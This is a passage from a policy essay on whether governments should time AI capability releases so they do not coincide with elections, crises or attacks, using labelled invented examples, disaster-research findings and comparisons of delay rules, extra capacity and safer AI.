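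Studies in the United States, China and Australia found that repeated exposure to disasters made mental health problems worse, so people do not simply get used to them. Relief can also take resources away from preparation. Haiti has received aid worth about a fifth of its government's annual budget, and most of it has gone to immediate needs. Buijs and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate how recovery fails, so we cannot tell from them how often countries get through a series of disasters without lasting harm.

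A society can survive each stress and still be heading for breakdown. Suppose, for example, that full capacity is 10. Each stress is brief, has a load of 7.5, and leaves capacity 3 points lower when it ends. Every year, capacity regains half of what is missing.

| Stress | Capacity at its start, with one stress a year | Capacity at its start, with one every two years |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 |
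| Second | 8.5 | 9.25 |
| Third | 7.75 | 9.06 |
| Fourth | 7.38 | 9.02 |

With one stress a year, the country breaks down at the fourth, although no two stresses overlap and the fourth is no larger than the others. With two-year gaps, capacity settles at 9 and the country can continue indefinitely. Raising full capacity from 10 to 11 would also prevent the breakdown, even with one stress a year, because capacity would then settle at 8.

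A planner can spot this failure by checking whether staffing, emergency funds and repair backlogs return to their earlier levels before the next stress. National averages can understate or overstate the problem. De Ruiter and colleagues point out that about 20 cyclones hit the Philippines each year, so the national government is always recovering from one, while most individual villages suffer damage from only one in a season. For AI, the gap should be long enough for whichever team has to handle every stress to recover, such as the engineers who coordinate software repairs. If that isn't possible, the government needs a second team, or a reserve fund that officials cannot spend on immediate relief.

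### Coincidences that someone chooses

The overlap calculations assumed that stresses start at random, but attackers can choose when to strike. In 2021, criminals attacked the meat company JBS over the Memorial Day weekend and the software firm Kaseya just before Independence Day, when many offices had few staff. In October 2020, US agencies warned hospitals already treating Covid-19 patients to expect a wave of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment to unlock them.

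Suppose a rival gains 100 from a successful attack but loses 30 by attempting one, whether or not it succeeds. In calm times an attack has a 20 percent chance of success, so the rival expects to lose 10 and does not try. During a constitutional crisis the chance rises to 50 percent, so the rival expects to gain 20 and attacks because of the crisis. In the earlier invented example, an institutional crisis was under way 20 percent of the time, so one in five randomly timed attacks would fall during one, but nearly all attacks would if attackers waited for a crisis.

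Holding back a release can deny the rival a new tool during the crisis, but it doesn't affect the tools the rival already has. Keeping the attack unprofitable would help more. If defenders could hold the attack's chance of success to 25 percent during the crisis, the rival would expect to lose 5. Defenders might do this with a response team that nobody may reassign to other emergencies.

Adversaries do not always attack when a defender is under strain. Brookings gave several reasons why China might hold back even while American weapons stocks are low. A planner can check records of attempted attacks to see whether attackers favor crises. If crises take up a fifth of the time but half of all attempts begin during them, attackers are probably timing their attempts, although the crises may also have given them new motives.

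*Warning shots for AI existential risk* adds that if a hostile state used AI to attack critical infrastructure, it would probably do so as part of a larger conflict. The public would then blame the rival and pay little attention to the AI. When an adversary deliberately makes stresses coincide, it can therefore also prevent people from learning what the technology did.

### Whether small crises lead to reform

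A *warning shot* is an event that makes a larger danger obvious while there is still time to act. One possible objection to a timing rule is that one large crisis could force reforms that several small ones would not. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* gives some support to this objection, arguing that an effective warning has to be sudden, unexpected and easy to trace to AI, and that people get used to harm that grows gradually. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* describes how organisations learn to ignore near misses because nothing terrible immediately follows.

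Suppose one large crisis has a 60 percent chance of producing reform and a 10 percent chance of causing breakdown, while each of three small crises has a 20 percent chance of reform and a 1 percent chance of breakdown. Together, the small crises have a 49 percent chance of producing reform, nearly as high as the large one's, and only a 3 percent chance of causing breakdown. If people get used to the small crises and the chance of reform falls with each crisis, from 20 percent to 10 and then 5, the total drops to 32 percent. Whether the large crisis is worth its extra danger depends on how strongly a crisis's size affects the chance of reform.

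The best broad test of whether disasters lead countries to improve their policies found no such effect. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) examined whether 85 countries that had more frequent or severe disasters in 2007–2011, relative to their own past, then made larger improvements to their policies for reducing disaster risk. They improved no more than the others, and if anything slightly less. Chile and Japan both had unusually severe disasters, but Chile reported a large improvement and Japan almost none.

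The scores in these data are unreliable because governments rated their own policies. The study also covers only eight years, so it provides little evidence about the rarest catastrophes. But individual cases also suggest that preparation matters more than the size of the disaster. The nuclear accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 both received the highest rating on the international scale. Chernobyl led to two binding treaties within five months, while Fukushima led to a non-binding plan. Chernobyl had spread radiation across many borders and exposed a gap in international law. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and the standing to draft treaties.

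Similarly, scientists announced the hole in the ozone layer in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. By then a United Nations body had prepared the negotiations and the chemical company DuPont had developed substitutes. A smaller disaster can be enough if the remedy is clear. AI Impacts notes that the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 phased in double hulls for tankers after a spill in Alaska. Covid-19 was a far larger disaster than any of these, yet the pandemic treaty that followed took more than three years to negotiate and has no direct means of enforcement.

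A large shock can also use up the capacity that reform requires. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* warns that a severe pandemic could keep governments too busy to regulate AI while AI development continued at nearly the same pace. It also doubts that people need a disaster to take a risk seriously, because governments understood the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one. This example is good evidence that leaders can take a forecast seriously, but weaker evidence that they will respond with restraint, since their first response was to build the bomb.

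Deliberately letting stresses coincide in the hope of reform would be a bad gamble. The danger of keeping them apart is that investigators treat each incident separately and keep recommending the same repairs, which nobody carries out. A public register could list those repairs with deadlines. Legislators could also draft a bill before the next incident and agree on what would trigger a vote.

### Delay powers that never end

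A government that can postpone a release in an emergency may also use that power for other purposes. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) describes how President Trump declared a national energy emergency on his first day back in office because of insufficient supply. Federal agencies used the declaration to keep coal plants open and scale back environmental reviews, while the administration tried to block new wind power, which would have added to the supply.

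Under US law, such declarations already lapse after a year unless the president renews them, as The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains. But renewal takes only a notice. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists an emergency over Iran that began in November 1979 and that the president renewed in November 2025. Congress could originally end an emergency without the president's signature, but the Supreme Court ruled that method unconstitutional in 1983. Congress now needs a two-thirds majority to overcome a veto.

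*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If the ordinary risk were 4 percent a year, it would rise to 7 percent. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), put the increase at 59 percent and compared emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse. Some of the increase probably reflects governments that were already in trouble when they declared the emergency.

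Temporary powers can also lead to permanent changes. The Israel Democracy Institute describes how India's government combined emergency measures with a constitutional change in 2018–2019 to end the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir.

Holding back AI releases during a disputed election is risky because government testers would have access to the most capable models while the public did not, and the testers' superiors might answer to one of the candidates. The law should therefore forbid officials from using a held model for anything except testing and defence, and an independent auditor should keep a log of who uses it.

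Unlike the national emergency system, the sample rule ends a hold if Congress does nothing. The rule also sets conditions that a court can check. Diamond notes that some emergency powers require only a declaration, which leaves courts with almost no standard to apply. Signs of abuse would include extensions without a new reason, holds on models that fall outside the test, and exceptions for favoured companies.

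### Timing compared with the alternatives

Other responses avoid some of these failures, but each works best under different conditions. The table shows the chance of breakdown in ten years under the same three invented stresses. As before, an overlap of all three has a 30 percent chance of causing breakdown, and a capability jump alone has a 1 percent chance.

| Response | Stresses are independent | A war also starts all three once a century | Officials miss half the occasions for a hold | Each jump has a 10 percent chance by itself |
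|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 percent | 7.4 percent | 4.5 percent | 24 percent |
| Timing: no jump may start during both crises (Rule A) | 3.0 percent | 6.0 percent | 3.7 percent | 23 percent |
| More capacity: an overlap is half as likely to cause breakdown | 3.5 percent | 5.0 percent | 3.5 percent | 23 percent |
| A smaller stress: institutional crises last half as long | 3.6 percent | 6.5 percent | 3.6 percent | 23 percent |
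| Safer AI: a jump by itself is half as dangerous | 3.3 percent | 6.2 percent | 3.3 percent | 14 percent |

The timing rule works best when the stresses are independent and officials recognise them in time. Extra capacity works best when a war starts all three, because it helps whatever caused the overlap. If a jump can easily cause a catastrophe by itself, only safer AI makes much difference. The last three responses work equally well whether or not officials recognise a crisis, because they don't depend on choosing a date.

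These results depend on each response achieving about as much as the others, which nobody has measured. The table probably understates the value of extra capacity and safer AI, because more software engineers would also help against a jump that came alone, and a safer model would do less harm during an overlap.

Capacity also has limits. Buijs and colleagues explain that a city with three main roads can lose one and still receive supplies, but a disaster that cuts two leaves it dependent on the third. Growing several crops likewise gives less protection when different hazards strike different crops at the same time. Insurance speeds up recovery, especially after consecutive disasters, but repeated losses can drive insurers away, as wildfires helped to do in California. A common cause can therefore create the need for capacity and remove that capacity at the same time, so backups should not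 all depend on the same power supply, software or staff.

The strongest case for timing is that it can work within days. Suppose a court must settle a disputed election within five weeks, and a company has just finished a model that is very good at finding software flaws. Its closest rival is eight months behind. If the company delays the release until the ruling, its customers lose five weeks of use. No hiring programme or safety project could achieve much in that time. The company can release the model sooner if the dispute ends early, and the delay takes no money or staff away from slower work on capacity.

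That argument depends on one actor controlling the date and on the other stress having a likely end. When a planner cannot say when the other stress will end, the losses from delay soon grow large, and building capacity is usually a better use of the effort. A government can also do both, as long as legislators do not treat a successful delay as a reason to cut the repair budget.

### Judging success when nothing happens

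If a hold works, the overlap it prevented never appears in any record. In the invented example, Rule A reduces triple overlaps from roughly one every 145 years to one every 530. But the chance of seeing none in 20 years is 87 percent without the rule and 96 percent with it. Someone who starts out thinking the rule has a 50 percent chance of working should raise that estimate only to about 52 percent after 20 years without a triple overlap.

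Officials can still test their judgement by recording it before a hold begins. They should write down which stress they want to avoid, when they expect it to end, how much harm an overlap would do, and what would show they were wrong. If they give each of ten disputes an 80 percent chance of ending within the hold, about eight should do so. If only four do, the officials are too optimistic about how soon crises end, and their holds will often end too early.

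Near misses can supply more evidence, and they should count as evidence of danger even though nothing bad followed. After a hold, auditors could test the model on copies of bank and hospital networks as they were on the day it would have been released. Suppose it breaks into 40 of 100 old copies but only 10 of 100 current ones. The delay reduced the danger, but through repairs to the networks, so the auditors should credit the repairs and ask whether engineers would have made them anyway. If the model breaks into 40 of each, the hold helped only if the country can now respond better.

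Since triple overlaps are rare, planners should also count more common ones, such as days when one agency handles two serious incidents. They should compare that count with the number expected by chance and with the count from before the rule. The average severity of the remaining overlaps would mislead them, as it does in forests. A rule removes the overlaps that are easiest to prevent, so the average may rise even as the total harm falls.

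Exercises can test the assumption that overlap does extra harm. Suppose organisers randomly divide 40 teams of officials into four groups and measure how long each team takes to order an urgent software repair. Teams with no other trouble take 10 hours on average. A simulated election dispute raises that to 14 hours, and a simulated bank run raises it to 16. If the two delays simply added up, teams facing both troubles would take 20 hours. If they take 30, the overlap itself has added 10 hours, which a timing rule could prevent. Officials in an exercise face no voters or real attackers, so the 10 hours are only a rough guide to a real crisis. The case for the rule would be much weaker if repeated exercises showed that teams facing both troubles took no longer than 20 hours.
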